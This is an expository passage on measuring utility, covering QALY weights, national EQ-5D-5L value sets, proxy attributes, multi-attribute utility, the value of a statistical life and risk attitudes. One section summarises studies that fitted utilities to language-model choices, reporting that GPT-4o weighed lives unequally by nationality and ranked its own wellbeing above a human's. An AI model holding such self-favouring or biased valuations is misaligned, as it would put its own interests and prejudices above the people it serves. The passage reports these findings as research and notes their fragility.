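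The ordinary time trade-off can't produce a negative weight, because nobody can live for fewer than zero healthy years. For these states, researchers therefore used to offer a choice between immediate death and ten years of life, with some years in the bad state followed by healthy ones. If six bad years and four healthy ones are as good as immediate death, then 6V + 4 = 0, and V is again −0.67.

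If someone needs nine healthy years to make up for one bad year, the bad year has a weight of −9. Because a few such answers can dominate an average, researchers often rescaled negative weights so that none fell below −1. The usual formula turns −9 into −0.9 and −0.67 into −0.4. But the −0.67 came from someone who needs four healthy years to make up for six bad ones, and −0.4 no longer fits that answer, since 6 × (−0.4) + 4 is 1.6 rather than 0.

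In newer studies, people imagine ten healthy years followed by ten years in the bad state, and say how many healthy years on their own would be as good. If someone says three, then 10 + 10V = 3, and the state's weight V is −0.7. The lowest possible weight is −1, from someone who would give up all ten healthy years to avoid the bad ones. Someone who thinks the state is even worse also gives it −1, because they have no more years to give up.

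The sign of a QALY weight has a practical consequence, unlike the sign of most utilities. A negative weight means that a state is worse than death, so keeping a patient alive in it reduces their total QALYs. The patient also prefers fewer years in that state, which reverses their preferences over gambles on length of life. Mutual utility independence therefore can't hold across all states of health unless we exclude those worse than death.

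### National scales

Most analysts have patients fill in a questionnaire, the EQ-5D-5L, rather than asking each one about gambles or trade-offs. It covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. Each of these five dimensions has five levels, from no problems to extreme problems, which makes 5⁵ = 3,125 possible states. A "value set" assigns a weight to every state, based on the preferences of a sample of the public, usually from the same country.

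Researchers had published 55 value sets for this questionnaire by May 2025, according to Thakumar, Kennedy-Martin and colleagues, in *How Far Have We Come With EQ-5D-5L Value Sets?* Norway required analysts to use its new value set from September 2025, according to *Impact of transitioning to newer utility on sex-specific quality-adjusted life expectancy*. Rowen, Mukuria and colleagues interviewed 1,200 people in the United Kingdom, mostly by video, for a UK value set published in 2026 (*A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L*). Yusuf, Ardo and colleagues interviewed 1,200 people in person for Nigeria's first value set, published the same year (*The EQ-5D-5L valuation study in Nigeria*).

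These studies valued about a hundred states directly and used statistical models to estimate the rest. In Nigeria, someone with extreme problems in all five areas has a weight of −0.733. If their problems with self-care improve from extreme to severe, the weight rises by 0.08 to −0.653.

| Value set | Year | Weight of the worst state |
|---|---|---|
| UK, older questionnaire with three levels | 1997 | −0.594 |
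| England | 2018 | −0.285 |
| UK | 2026 | −0.567 |
| Nigeria | 2026 | −0.733 |

Ten years in the worst state therefore count as a loss of 2.85 QALYs on the English scale and 7.33 on the Nigerian one. Part of the difference may come from what people in each country value, but methods matter too. *Valuing health-related quality of life* (2018), which introduced the English value set, reports that 5.1% of states were worse than death, compared with more than a third in the older British set. An official review later raised concerns about how the English researchers conducted some interviews and modelled the answers. Cheng and colleagues say these findings remain contested.

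The choice between the newer British scales makes little difference for most people. Cheng and colleagues scored the same 7,169 adults on both, and the average was 0.891 on the 2026 scale and 0.885 on the English one. The gap was larger among people who described their health as very bad, who averaged 0.243 on the 2026 scale and 0.313 on the English one.

Replacing the 1997 scale has had larger effects. NICE has used the 2026 value set since August 27, 2026, partly because the old one relied on interviews from the early 1990s. *Switching From EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England* (Biz, Hernández Alava and Wailoo, 2026) recalculated the results of 39 earlier decisions about treatments. In the 17 decisions about cancer, the QALYs gained from treatment rose by 12.5% on average. In 11 decisions about non-cancer treatments that improve health without prolonging life, they fell by 37.5%.

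These results go in opposite directions because the new scale generally raises weights, especially for severe conditions. Suppose it raises the weight of a condition from 0.4 to 0.6 when untreated, and from 0.8 to 0.9 when treatment relieves the symptoms. An extra year of life with the untreated condition then counts as 0.6 QALYs instead of 0.4, but a year of relief counts as 0.3 instead of 0.4. These values change even though the treatments work as well as before, death is still 0 and a year in full health is still 1.

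## How should concrete measures be chosen and combined?

A QALY combines only two measures, health and length of life, and most public decisions involve more. Suppose Nadia runs road safety in a region where 40 people die on the roads each year. She can spend up to $100 million, and she wants to reduce deaths, injuries and spending. To compare plans, she needs an attribute for each aim, which is a measurable feature of outcomes that shows how far a plan achieves that aim.

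### Five tests for an attribute

Keeney and Gregory (2005), in *Selecting Attributes to Measure the Achievement of Objectives*, list five properties that a good attribute should have. We can apply each of them to Nadia's roads:

- Unambiguous: people who know the facts should all arrive at the same number. "Road deaths" needs a time limit, because some victims die weeks after the crash.
- Comprehensive: the attribute should cover everything relevant to the aim, and any value judgements built into it should be acceptable. A count of deaths treats a child and a ninety-year-old alike, while a count of years of life lost treats the child's death as far worse.
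- Direct: it should measure what Nadia cares about. The number of speed cameras she installs fails this test.
- Operational: she should be able to get the figures, and to say how much of one attribute she would give up for another.
- Understandable: the people who decide and the people who pay should know what a change of ten means.

These properties can conflict. Deaths are the most direct measure of how dangerous a junction is, but a junction may have only one death in five years, so Nadia would wait a long time to learn whether a new traffic light had helped.

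Keeney and Gregory also distinguish natural, constructed and proxy attributes. A natural attribute is one that people already use and understand, such as deaths or dollars. Injuries have no good natural attribute, because a count gives a broken wrist the same weight as paralysis. Nadia could instead construct a scale with a written description of each level, from 1 (bruises) to 5 (injuries that threaten life). The EQ-5D-5L health questionnaire is a constructed scale of this kind. Somebody still has to value the levels, because their numbers don't measure how much worse one is than another. A level 4 injury could be fifty times as bad as a level 2. A proxy attribute measures something connected with the aim, such as average speed or the number of collisions.

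Even listing the aims takes work. Franco and Montibeller (2011), in *Problem Structuring for MCDA*, call this stage "far from trivial", partly because people also struggle to think of good options. An attribute can only help Nadia choose among plans that someone has proposed.

### When a proxy becomes the target

Suppose Nadia's engineers have collision figures for every road, and in past years there has been about one death per hundred collisions. Collisions are frequent and easy to count, so she decides to fund the projects that prevent the most collisions. Each of these projects costs $2 million.

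| Project | Collisions prevented per year | Deaths prevented per year |
|---|---|---|
| Resurfacing sharp bends | 100 | 1.0 |
| Enforcing speed limits | 120 | 1.3 |
| Markings and mirrors in car parks | 400 | 0 |
| A barrier between opposing lanes | −40 | 3.0 |

The proxy works well for the first two projects. But Nadia's ranking puts the car parks first, although nobody dies there, and the barrier last. The barrier prevents head-on crashes, but it adds collisions because drivers who would once have drifted across an empty lane now scrape it. With $4 million, Nadia would fund the car parks and the speed limits and prevent 1.3 deaths a year, whereas funding the barrier and the speed limits would have prevented 4.3.

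The ratio of one death to a hundred collisions was correct for the region's past mix of crashes, but a particular project may prevent a different mix. When Nadia searches for the projects that do best on the proxy, she tends to find those for which the ratio is wrong, and a wider search would probably find worse ones.

Other people can also change their behavior in response to the measure. If Nadia rewards districts for reporting fewer collisions, the easiest way for them to earn the reward is to leave more collisions unreported, much as a machine could tamper with its paperclip counter.

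She can still use the collision figures as evidence. Her engineers could use them to estimate how many deaths each type of project prevents, taking speed and direction into account, and she could then rank the projects by those estimates. The estimates may be wrong, but new data can correct them, whereas more data on collisions would not have corrected the original ranking.

### When can we add the scores?

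To keep the arithmetic short, let's leave injuries aside and say that Nadia's plans will result in between 20 and 40 deaths a year and cost between nothing and $100 million. It is tempting to give deaths one utility, cost another, and add them up. This works only if her preferences have a certain structure, which we can test with two lotteries:

- an even chance of 20 deaths at no cost, or 40 deaths at a cost of $100 million;
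- an even chance of 20 deaths at a cost of $100 million, or 40 deaths at no cost.

Both lotteries give an even chance of each death toll and an even chance of each cost. They differ only in whether the lower death toll comes with the lower cost or the higher one. Nadia's preferences satisfy additive independence if she is indifferent between these two lotteries and between every other pair built the same way from two death tolls and two costs.

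The decision theorist Peter Fishburn proved that utility is then a sum of separate utilities, one for each attribute. With two attributes, the proof takes one line. Let x₀ and y₀ be the worst levels of deaths and cost, and set U(x₀, y₀) = 0. For any other levels x and y, the indifference gives

½U(x, y) + ½U(x₀, y₀) = ½U(x, y₀) + ½U(x₀, y), so U(x, y) = U(x, y₀) + U(x₀, y).

The first term on the right depends only on deaths and the second only on cost. Fishburn's theorem covers any number of attributes of any kind, including ones that aren't quantities.

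*Pinpointing Utility* applies the test to sandwiches and sunshine. If someone is indifferent between a coin flip for both or neither and a coin flip for only the sandwich or only the sunshine, we can add their utilities. A sandwich has a utility of 1 and sunshine has a utility of 3⅓, so a sunny day with a sandwich has a utility of 4⅓.

Suppose Nadia passes the test. We can now build her utility function in three steps.

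We first hold the cost fixed and vary only the number of deaths. If Nadia is risk-neutral in deaths, her utility falls in a straight line from 1 at 20 deaths to 0 at 40, so 30 deaths have a utility of 0.5. If she is also risk-neutral in cost, her utility for cost falls from 1 at no cost to 0 at $100 million.

Next, we find how much each attribute matters, using the standard gamble described in the lecture slides *Multi-attribute Utility Functions*. We offer Nadia a choice between a certain outcome, with the best result on deaths and the worst on cost, and a lottery that gives the best result on both with probability p and the worst on both otherwise. If she is indifferent when p is 0.75, deaths have a weight of 0.75. Under additive independence the weights must add up to 1, so cost has a weight of 0.25.

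Finally, we multiply and add:

U = 0.75 × (utility of deaths) + 0.25 × (utility of cost).

| Plan | Deaths | Cost | Utility of deaths | Utility of cost | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barriers | 26 | $60 million | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.625 |
| Speed cameras | 30 | $10 million | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.600 |
| No change | 40 | $0 | 0 | 1 | 0.250 |

Nadia should build the barriers. The weights are meaningful only for the ranges used to set them. If the most she could spend were $200 million, the worst result on cost would be twice as bad, and cost would need a larger weight even though her preferences hadn't changed. So we can't find the weights by asking people whether deaths are "three times as important as money".

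### What changes when the test fails

Now suppose that Nadia especially dreads a $100 million programme that saves nobody, so she prefers the second lottery, which rules it out. The best result on deaths with the worst on cost still has a utility of 0.75, but the best result on cost with the worst on deaths now has a utility of 0.55 instead of 0.25. Adding these two weights would give the best result on both measures a utility of 1.3, above the maximum of 1.

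We can still use a fairly simple formula if her preferences satisfy a weaker condition. One attribute is utility independent of another if preferences over lotteries in the first, with the second held fixed, don't depend on the level of the second. The course notes *Multiattribute Utility Theory* contrast this with preferential independence, which involves no lotteries. If a traveller prefers afternoon flights to morning ones whatever the ticket costs, departure time is preferentially independent of price. For utility independence, the price must also not affect the traveller's preferences about a coin toss between morning and afternoon.

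If deaths and cost are each utility independent of the other, Nadia's utility has an extra term in which the two utilities are multiplied together:

U = 0.75u + 0.55v − 0.3uv,

where u is the utility of deaths and v the utility of cost. The −0.3 brings the best result on both back to 1. Panchal, in *Multi-attribute Utility Theory*, covers conditions and formulas of this kind for more than two attributes, following a standard textbook by Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa.

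The barriers now score 0.661 and the speed cameras 0.735. An analyst who assumed additive independence would have asked Nadia only for the first weight, worked out the second by subtraction, and recommended the wrong plan.

Health and length of life fail the test in the opposite direction. Suppose Eva, the patient with 25 years to live, must choose between two lotteries. The first offers an even chance of 25 healthy years or immediate death while ill. The second offers an even chance of 25 years with the condition or immediate death while healthy. By the zero-condition, the two immediate deaths are equally good, so she must prefer the first lottery if she prefers being healthy to being ill. Adding a utility for health to a utility for years would make the lotteries equally good, so QALYs multiply the two utilities instead.

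### Exchange rates

When Nadia's preferences were additive, preventing one death added 0.75/20 = 0.0375 to her utility, and saving $1 million added 0.25/100 = 0.0025. So she would spend 0.0375/0.0025 = 15 million dollars to prevent one more death. This is her exchange rate, the amount of one good she would give up for a small amount of another.

That rate was the same for every plan only because both utilities were straight lines and we could add them. With the extra term, the value of preventing a death depends on how much Nadia has already spent, and the value of money depends on how many people are dying. Her rate is about $9.3 million per death if she has chosen the barriers, $6 million if she has chosen the cameras, and $4.1 million if she has done nothing. So when we give an exchange rate we have to state the starting position, just as we have to state a level of wealth when we give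 the value of a dollar.

Exchange rates don't require von Neumann–Morgenstern utility. A shopper who would swap three pears for one apple has an exchange rate without ever considering a gamble. More generally, if we replace a utility function with any other that gives the same ranking of riskless outcomes, the utility gains from small improvements in each good are all multiplied by the same factor at a given position. The factor cancels when we divide one gain by another to get the exchange rate.

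For this reason, we can't tell from an exchange rate that either good is the unit of utility. Suppose two officials both value preventing a death at $15 million, however many deaths have already been prevented and dollars saved. Let s be 15 for each death prevented plus 1 for each million dollars saved. If one official's utility is s and the other's is √s, they make the same choices between certain outcomes but, like Ann and Bob with their paperclips, disagree about some gambles. If we know only the exchange rate, we can express any certain outcome in deaths prevented or dollars saved, but we can't predict which gambles either official would accept.

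Some preferences have no useful exchange rate. *The Smooth Value of Lumpy Goods* describes Teddy, who uses his free time to watch half-hour television programmes. Ten extra minutes are worth nothing to him unless they complete a half hour, so his rate is zero for most amounts of free time, and his utility jumps at each full half hour. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms allow this, because they don't require utility to rise smoothly with the amount of a good.

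The essay's other example is Monica, who always prefers more money, however much leisure she loses, and considers leisure only when two options pay the same. If amounts of money can vary continuously, no utility function can represent her preferences, even among outcomes that are certain. Each amount of money would need its own interval of utilities, running from no leisure to a whole day of it, and the intervals could not overlap. Each interval would contain a different rational number, but there are fewer rational numbers than amounts of money.

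Politicians sometimes say that no sum of money is worth a human life. Taken literally, this gives preventing deaths absolute priority, as Monica gives money. Such a politician would have to spend the whole budget on removing a one-in-a-billion chance of a single death before repairing any school. Nearly everyone accepts small risks for money or convenience, and we can use these choices to calculate an exchange rate between money and lives.

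### The value of a statistical life

Suppose people like Omar would pay up to $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 risk of dying. The exchange rate between money and risk is

$1,000 ÷ 1/10,000 = $10,000,000.

Economists call this the value of a statistical life. If 10,000 people each pay $1,000 for a safety measure that removes this risk, they raise $10 million and prevent one death on average. Nobody knows beforehand whose death it will be, so the $10 million is not a price on a particular person's life.

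The $10 million isn't what Omar would pay to avoid certain death, and may be far more than he owns. Suppose he has $500,000, logarithmic utility for money, and no interest in what happens to his money after he dies. Let being dead have a utility of 0 and being alive with his present wealth a utility of 20. If he pays $x to remove a risk p, the most he should pay satisfies

20 + log(1 − x/500,000) = (1 − p) × 20.

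If somebody instead offers him $x to accept a new risk p, the least he should take satisfies

(1 − p) × (20 + log(1 + x/500,000)) = 20.

| Risk of death | Most he would pay to remove it | Least he would take to accept it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $999 | $1,001 |
| 1 in 100 | $90,600 | $111,900 |
| 1 in 10 | $432,300 | $4.1 million |
| Certain | $500,000 | no sum is enough |

For the smallest risk, both answers imply a value of about $10 million per statistical life. For a risk of 1 in 10, the first implies $4.3 million and the second $41 million. The calculation is reliable only for small risks, where Omar's wealth barely changes and his utility is nearly linear in wealth.

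Agencies use these figures in cost-benefit analysis, which adds up what a policy is worth in money to each person it affects. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently sets the value at $14.2 million for analyses with a 2025 base year. The method comes from the department's earlier *Guidance on Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life* (2013), which took a value of $9.1 million for 2012 from empirical studies. The department has since raised it for inflation and for growth in real incomes, because richer people will pay more to avoid the same risk. The dollar value of a statistical life therefore rose 56% in thirteen years without anyone deciding that lives matter more.

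Such changes can affect decisions. Nadia's barriers cost $50 million more than the cameras and prevent four more deaths, or $12.5 million for each additional death prevented. The barriers are worth the extra money if preventing a death is valued at $14.2 million. They would not have been worth it at the department's 2021 figure of $11.8 million, unless they had also been cheaper to build then.

Health services use a different kind of exchange rate, between money and QALYs. For many years NICE usually recommended treatments if they cost less than £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY gained. In December 2025 it announced a higher range, £25,000 to £35,000. In the United States, the Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, a non-profit that assesses drug prices, has used $100,000 to $150,000.

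If we spread $14.2 million over forty remaining years of life, each year comes to $355,000, far more than any of these thresholds. The value of a statistical life is an estimate of what people would pay with their own money to reduce a risk, whereas NICE has to consider what a health service with a limited budget could do for other patients with the same money.

Agencies also disagree about what counts as one life. In April 2024 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, which regulates goods such as cots and toys, issued guidance that valued a child's life at twice an adult's. The commission withdrew it on February 24, 2026, and returned to a single value for all ages, according to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*. The commission's notice in the Federal Register (2026) quotes the economist Kip Viscusi, who wrote in 2023 that there was "no sound rationale" for the proposal.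 A more accurate count of deaths could not have settled the dispute, because it concerned the value judgements covered by Keeney and Gregory's test of comprehensiveness.

### Exchange rates from language models

Researchers have also looked for exchange rates in the answers of large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. For *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak", and had 23 models choose between two at a time, answering only "A" or "B". They presented each pair in both orders and repeated the questions because the answers varied.

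They then fitted a statistical model that goes back to Louis Thurstone, the psychologist whose idea Mosteller and Nogee borrowed. It treats the utility of each outcome as a random draw from a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is

Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. A computer finds the means and variances that best match the choices.

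To find exchange rates, Mazeika and colleagues included different numbers of lives saved in different countries and fitted a curve for each country, U(N) = a log N + b, where N is the number of lives saved. Saving some number of lives in one country is as good as saving some number in another when the two curves give the same utility. For GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, about ten American lives had the same utility as one Japanese life. GPT-4o's own wellbeing ranked above that of a middle-class American.

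The unit of these utilities comes from the noise in the answers. If the two variances add up to 1, outcomes are one unit apart when the model picks the one with higher utility 84% of the time, and two units apart at 98%. A model with the same ranking but less consistent answers would have smaller gaps between its utilities, and a model that never varied its answers would have no finite gaps.

The fit doesn't use lotteries. Suppose all the variances are equal, and a model chooses A over B 84% of the time and B over C 84% of the time. The fit then puts B halfway between A and C, but this doesn't imply that the model would be indifferent between B and a coin toss between A and C. Mazeika and colleagues tested this with questions about lotteries, and found that a lottery's fitted utility was closer to the expected utility of its prizes in more capable models. Scales based on choice frequencies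 and scales based on lotteries may therefore roughly agree for those models, though their definitions don't guarantee it.

The exchange rates are also very sensitive to small errors. If two countries' curves have the same slope a, the rate between them is e^(g/a), where g is the gap in height between the curves. With a slope of 0.5, a gap of 1.15 units gives a rate of about ten to one, while a gap of 0.8 gives only about five to one.

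The wording of the question also affects the exchange rate. A reader who reran the test on GPT-4o got a rate of about six American lives to one Japanese life with the original question. When each option also said that the people in the other option would die, the rate fell to 1.7. The original question doesn't specify what happens to those people, so the two versions may describe different outcomes.

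In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) had GPT-4o rate its preference between countries on a scale. It favoured some countries over others when the scale had four points and no neutral answer, but chose "No preference" in every comparison when a neutral fifth point was added. The forced answers may reflect slight tendencies that matter only when a model can't rate two outcomes as equal.

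In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) repeated the method with five models and 50 outcomes, and placed the questions inside tasks such as writing a news article or a Reddit post. They gave "no change" a utility of 0, since pairwise choices don't determine a zero point. The overall ranking hardly changed between tasks. But for the median pair of outcomes, the ratio of utilities was 2.47 times as large in one context as in another, and for lives compared with money it was 1.89 times as large. They conclude that the monetary value of a life can nearly double, but this follows only if utility is proportional to money. If utility is logarithmic in money, the change in dollars could be much larger.

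A single utility for each outcome may also be too simple. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports that several hidden rankings predict models' choices better than a single ranking does. The study covered factual comparisons, such as city populations, as well as jokes and moral dilemmas.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, found that fitted utilities predicted 94% of further choices by seven newer models. They then gave the models writing tasks and promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the work won a competition. Judges who didn't know the promised outcome preferred the work done for a high-utility outcome 51% of the time, which is close to chance. When the prompt instead stressed how important it was to do well, the judges preferred that work 77% of the time. The fitted utilities therefore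 predicted the models' answers to more questions of the same kind, but not the quality of their work.

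## Does a utility number measure anything beyond choices under risk?

In a standard gamble, the traveller choosing among cities placed Bangkok three quarters of the way up from Amsterdam to Cardiff. Bangkok may have scored well partly because it was the option without any risk and the traveller dislikes gambling. So the score doesn't show that moving from Amsterdam to Bangkok matters three times as much to the traveller as moving from Bangkok to Cardiff.

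Suppose our unit of utility is the rescue of one stranger, and another outcome has a utility of 10. We then know which gambles between them the agent would accept. This doesn't settle whether the agent also wants the other outcome ten times as much as the rescue, a question economists argued about through the 1950s.

### An index of choices

Many economists who accepted von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory had learned from the ordinalists to distrust the idea that satisfaction can be measured. According to *Expected utility*, a short essay on the theory's history, Savage warned against confusing the new numbers with "the now almost obsolete notion of utility in riskless situations", and Kenneth Arrow thought measurable utility under certainty "a meaningless concept". Milton Friedman wanted to rename the utility function a "choice-generating function", as Alaoui and Penta recount in *What's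 in a u?* (2025). William Baumol titled a 1958 paper "The Cardinal Utility Which Is Ordinal". The numbers form an interval scale, but on this view they only rank lotteries.

According to Moscati and Zappia's *Between Worlds* (2024), Daniel Ellsberg was the first to clarify, in 1954, the unusual sense in which von Neumann and Morgenstern used the word "utility". Jevons had hoped to measure how much people want things they are sure to get, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern considered only risky choices. The two methods could give different numbers for the same person without either being mistaken.

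We can even describe a utility without mentioning wants. *Expected Utility without Utility* (Castagnoli and Li Calzi, 1995) interprets a lottery's expected utility as the probability that it beats another, independent lottery. For example, Carol the collector's utility for n paperclips, n/(n + 1,000), can be read as the probability that n paperclips reach a random target. She then has a 60% chance of reaching the target with 1,500 paperclips, and a 40% chance with a coin flip between 4,000 and none. Carol makes the same choices as someone who only wants the best chance of reaching the target.

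Bernoulli used his logarithm to measure the benefit that wealth brings a person, whether or not that person ever gambles. Broome gave the name "Bernoulli's hypothesis" to the claim that von Neumann–Morgenstern utility measures a person's good.

Allais rejected both views. He thought that people have a measurable utility for sure amounts of wealth, but that we need to describe their attitude to risk separately. Later theories do this by letting people give extra weight to the chances of the best or worst results. A simple example is the woman who valued every dollar equally but treated a 50% chance as if it were 42%.

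### Several utilities, or one measured badly?

Operationalism is the view that the procedure for measuring a concept defines it. The physicist Percy Bridgman, who proposed it in 1927, accepted that length measured with a ruler and length measured with light are strictly two concepts. Economists took a similar doctrine from the logical positivists, philosophers who held that only verifiable statements have meaning. *Individual and Social Welfare* (2022) quotes Paul Samuelson's version from 1947: "every assumption either places restrictions on our empirical data or is meaningless".

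In Wakker and Deneffe's experiment, standard gambles and the trade-off method gave different utilities for the same sum of money. A strict operationalist has to say that the two methods measure different quantities and that both figures are correct. But then we could never call a method biased or try to correct it, as researchers did with two of the older methods. Their corrected results agreed with the trade-off method's, which we would expect if there were one quantity that some methods measure badly.

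Thermometers once posed the same problem. A mercury thermometer and an alcohol thermometer can agree at the freezing and boiling points of water but disagree in between, because the two liquids expand differently as they warm. Physicists looked for a theory that could explain the disagreement rather than concluding that there were two kinds of temperature.

Sometimes, though, there are two quantities. In the 1990s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman distinguished decision utility, which we infer from choices, from experienced utility, which is how good or bad an experience feels while it lasts. In one experiment, people held a hand in painfully cold water, at 14 °C, for a minute. In another trial they did the same, then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to 15 °C, which still hurt. Most chose to repeat the longer trial. If we add up the pain moment by moment, as Jevons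 did with his curves, the longer trial is worse. People chose by what they remembered, so correcting for errors in their choices would not turn those choices into a measure of pain.

If people made no mistakes, procedures that use lotteries to measure utility would agree for anyone who satisfied von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, but procedures without lotteries might still give that person different numbers.

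### Choices as evidence

Few philosophers now accept the positivism behind the ordinalists' doubts. One reason, according to *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, is that a scientific claim usually has observable consequences only in combination with other claims. It also notes that psychologists struggled to explain even simple animals' behaviour without mentioning goals. But it takes part of the ordinalists' challenge seriously. A number has to represent some fact that doesn't itself involve numbers, and a natural place to look for that fact is in what an agent is prepared to do. For example, if someone gets up out of a sense of duty, it is hard to understand the claim that their desire to stay in bed was stronger.

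Utility can't be defined by choices alone, however. Suppose someone wants peace in Syria and the ability to play the piano. To compare these on a utility scale, we would offer them a choice between peace for certain and a lottery that gives peace with probability 1/4 and the ability to play with probability 3/4. Anyone who believed the offer was real would learn that one of the two was within reach, and so would no longer have the beliefs we set out to study. Choices are also ambiguous. A person who takes an apple over a banana may be indifferent, or may think the banana is made of wax. We want the agent's ranking given their present beliefs and desires, and the choices they would make are only evidence of it.

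Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, has a different objection to defining utilities by preferences. If an agent's utilities are just whatever numbers fit its preferences, "maximise expected utility" isn't advice. When the preferences don't fit the numbers, we have assigned the wrong numbers, and the agent hasn't made a mistake. Easwaran prefers to start with probabilities and utilities and work out which preferences the agent ought to have. He begins with a few clear cases where the agent should prefer one option, then adds cases where the agent should be indifferent. If the agent should prefer A to B and be indifferent between B and C, it should also prefer A to C. At each stage he checks that no new requirement contradicts an earlier one.

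This makes expected utility a standard that agents can fail to meet. But it also requires Bangkok's utility to represent something before we ask the traveller about any gamble.

### Comparing improvements without lotteries

A utility number might also measure the strength of a preference. In 1926, the year Ramsey wrote about gambles, the Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch proposed axioms for comparing such strengths. *On the notion of measurable utility* (Caldini, 2020) traces the idea through the work of Oskar Lange and Franz Alt in the 1930s, Patrick Suppes and Muriel Winet in 1955, and Lloyd Shapley in 1975.

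The agent ranks exchanges as well as outcomes. Let (x, y) stand for getting x in place of y. We look for a function V such that (x, y) is at least as great an improvement as (z, w) exactly when

V(x) − V(y) ≥ V(z) − V(w).

Shapley's version needs complete and transitive rankings of both outcomes and exchanges, and three further axioms:

- Consistency: getting x in place of z is at least as great an improvement as getting y in place of z exactly when x is at least as good as y.
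- Crossover: if (x, y) and (z, w) are equal improvements, so are (x, z) and (y, w).
- Continuity: small changes in the outcomes never cause a sudden jump in the ranking of exchanges.

If the outcomes form a continuous range, such as amounts of money, these axioms guarantee that V exists. Only its zero and unit are arbitrary, so V is an interval scale, like the one we get from lotteries.

To build the scale, we again choose two anchors and call them 0 and 1. We then look for an outcome that improves on the lower anchor by as much as the upper anchor improves on it. That outcome gets 0.5, and we can divide each half in the same way. Suppose the traveller says that getting Bangkok instead of Amsterdam is as great an improvement as getting Cardiff instead of Bangkok. Then V(Bangkok) = 0.5, whereas the standard gamble gave U(Bangkok) = 0.75.

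These answers are consistent. Both functions put the trips in the same order, so U must rise whenever V does. But no axiom links lotteries to strength of preference, so U needn't be a linear function of V. For example, U = 1 − (1 − V)² fits all three cities. A traveller with this function is cautious about gambles over V itself.

The weakness of this method is that it relies mostly on what people tell us, since nobody can swap Amsterdam for Bangkok and Bangkok for Cardiff side by side and choose between the swaps. Suppes and Winet were willing to trust introspection. In the nineteenth century, Francis Edgeworth had hoped to use the smallest noticeable increase in pleasure as a unit, an idea he took from experiments on how people perceive weight and heat. Caldini thinks we don't yet know whether comparisons between improvements can be observed and reproduced.

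*What is risk aversion* reaches an interval scale in another way. It extends Jeffrey's theory to propositions about chances, such as "I have a 75% chance of going to Cardiff", and lets the agent value these chances in any way. The agent's attitude to risk is then one more desire, and we can measure the others without assuming anything about it.

### A second good as a yardstick

Alaoui and Penta try to separate the value of money from the attitude to risk while keeping all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. They imagine two observers who see the same cautious choices. One thinks the agent is cautious because extra money matters less and less, and the other thinks the agent simply dislikes risk. To settle the dispute, Alaoui and Penta introduce a second good to measure the value of money against. An ideal "yardstick" has to meet two conditions, where m is an amount of money and y an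 amount of the yardstick:

- Yardstick under certainty: there is a rising function f such that the agent prefers m and y to m′ and y′ exactly when f(m) + y is greater than f(m′) + y′. The amount of yardstick that makes up for a given loss of money therefore never depends on how much yardstick the agent already has.
- Yardstick neutrality: when y is the same in every prize, its level makes no difference to how the agent ranks lotteries over money.

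By the condition on certainty, the agent's utility must be some rising function g of f(m) + y. By neutrality, g(f(m) + y) and g(f(m)) rank lotteries over money in the same way, so they can differ only in their zero and unit. Pfanzagl's condition led to the same requirement, and the solution is the same here. Utility for money is

u(m) = g(f(m)), where g(x) = x or g(x) = (1 − e^(−αx))/α,

and α can be any number except 0. The function f records what money is worth in units of the yardstick, without any risk. The number α records the agent's attitude to "pure risk", positive for someone who dislikes it and negative for someone who likes it.

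Economists often measure the caution in a utility function u by −u″/u′, its curvature divided by its slope. Since u′ = g′f′ and u″ = g″(f′)² + g′f″, and −g″/g′ is always α,

−u″(m)/u′(m) = α f′(m) + (−f″(m)/f′(m)).

The last term is the caution that comes from each extra dollar being worth less than the one before. The term with α comes from the attitude to risk itself, and it has a larger effect where an extra dollar adds more value on the yardstick.

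Suppose that for Paula, Ravi and Sofia alike, every doubling of wealth is worth one unit of the yardstick, so f(m) = log₂(m/50,000). They differ only in α. Each considers two coin flips. The first will leave them with either $50,000 or $200,000. In the second, they start with $100,000 and win or lose $1,000.

| | α | Certainty equivalent of the large flip | Would pay to avoid the small flip | Part due to the value of money | Part due to pure risk |
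|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paula | 0 | $100,000 | $5.00 | $5.00 | $0 |
| Ravi | 1 | $74,000 | $12.21 | $5.00 | $7.21 |
| Sofia | −1 | $135,100 | −$2.21 | $5.00 | −$7.21 |

For Ravi, the expected value of g for the large flip is ½ × 0 + ½ × (1 − e⁻²) = 0.432. A sure 0.566 yardstick units, or $74,000, has the same value, since 1 − e^(−0.566) = 0.432. Sofia prefers the large flip to a sure $125,000, its average payoff, even though each extra dollar is worth less to her than the one before.

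Gambles over money alone cannot reveal these differences in α, because someone who is neutral about pure risk but for whom money loses its value faster would choose the same gambles as Ravi. We can tell the two apart only by asking how much of the yardstick each would trade for money.

The result is useful for thinking about firms, many of which buy insurance even though economists often assume that a profit-maximising firm must be indifferent to risk. An American firm's yardstick is dollars, so f(m) = m. Since α can still be positive, the firm can value every dollar equally and also insure its factories. This gives a clear meaning to one version of "a util is a dollar", because the firm's f counts dollars even if its von Neumann–Morgenstern utility does not.

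Alaoui and Penta use a racing driver to show why caution in one part of life may not carry over to another. The driver insures his property but takes great risks on the track. If he is so rich that every dollar is worth about the same to him, his insurance suggests that he dislikes risk itself. His driving then suggests that each further success on the track is worth more to him than the last, by enough to outweigh that dislike.

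### Could a real good be the yardstick?

Most people aren't firms, and the ideal yardstick is imaginary. A real substitute should at least pass two tests based on choices. How much of the substitute a person has must affect neither the rate at which they would trade it for money nor their choices among gambles over money.

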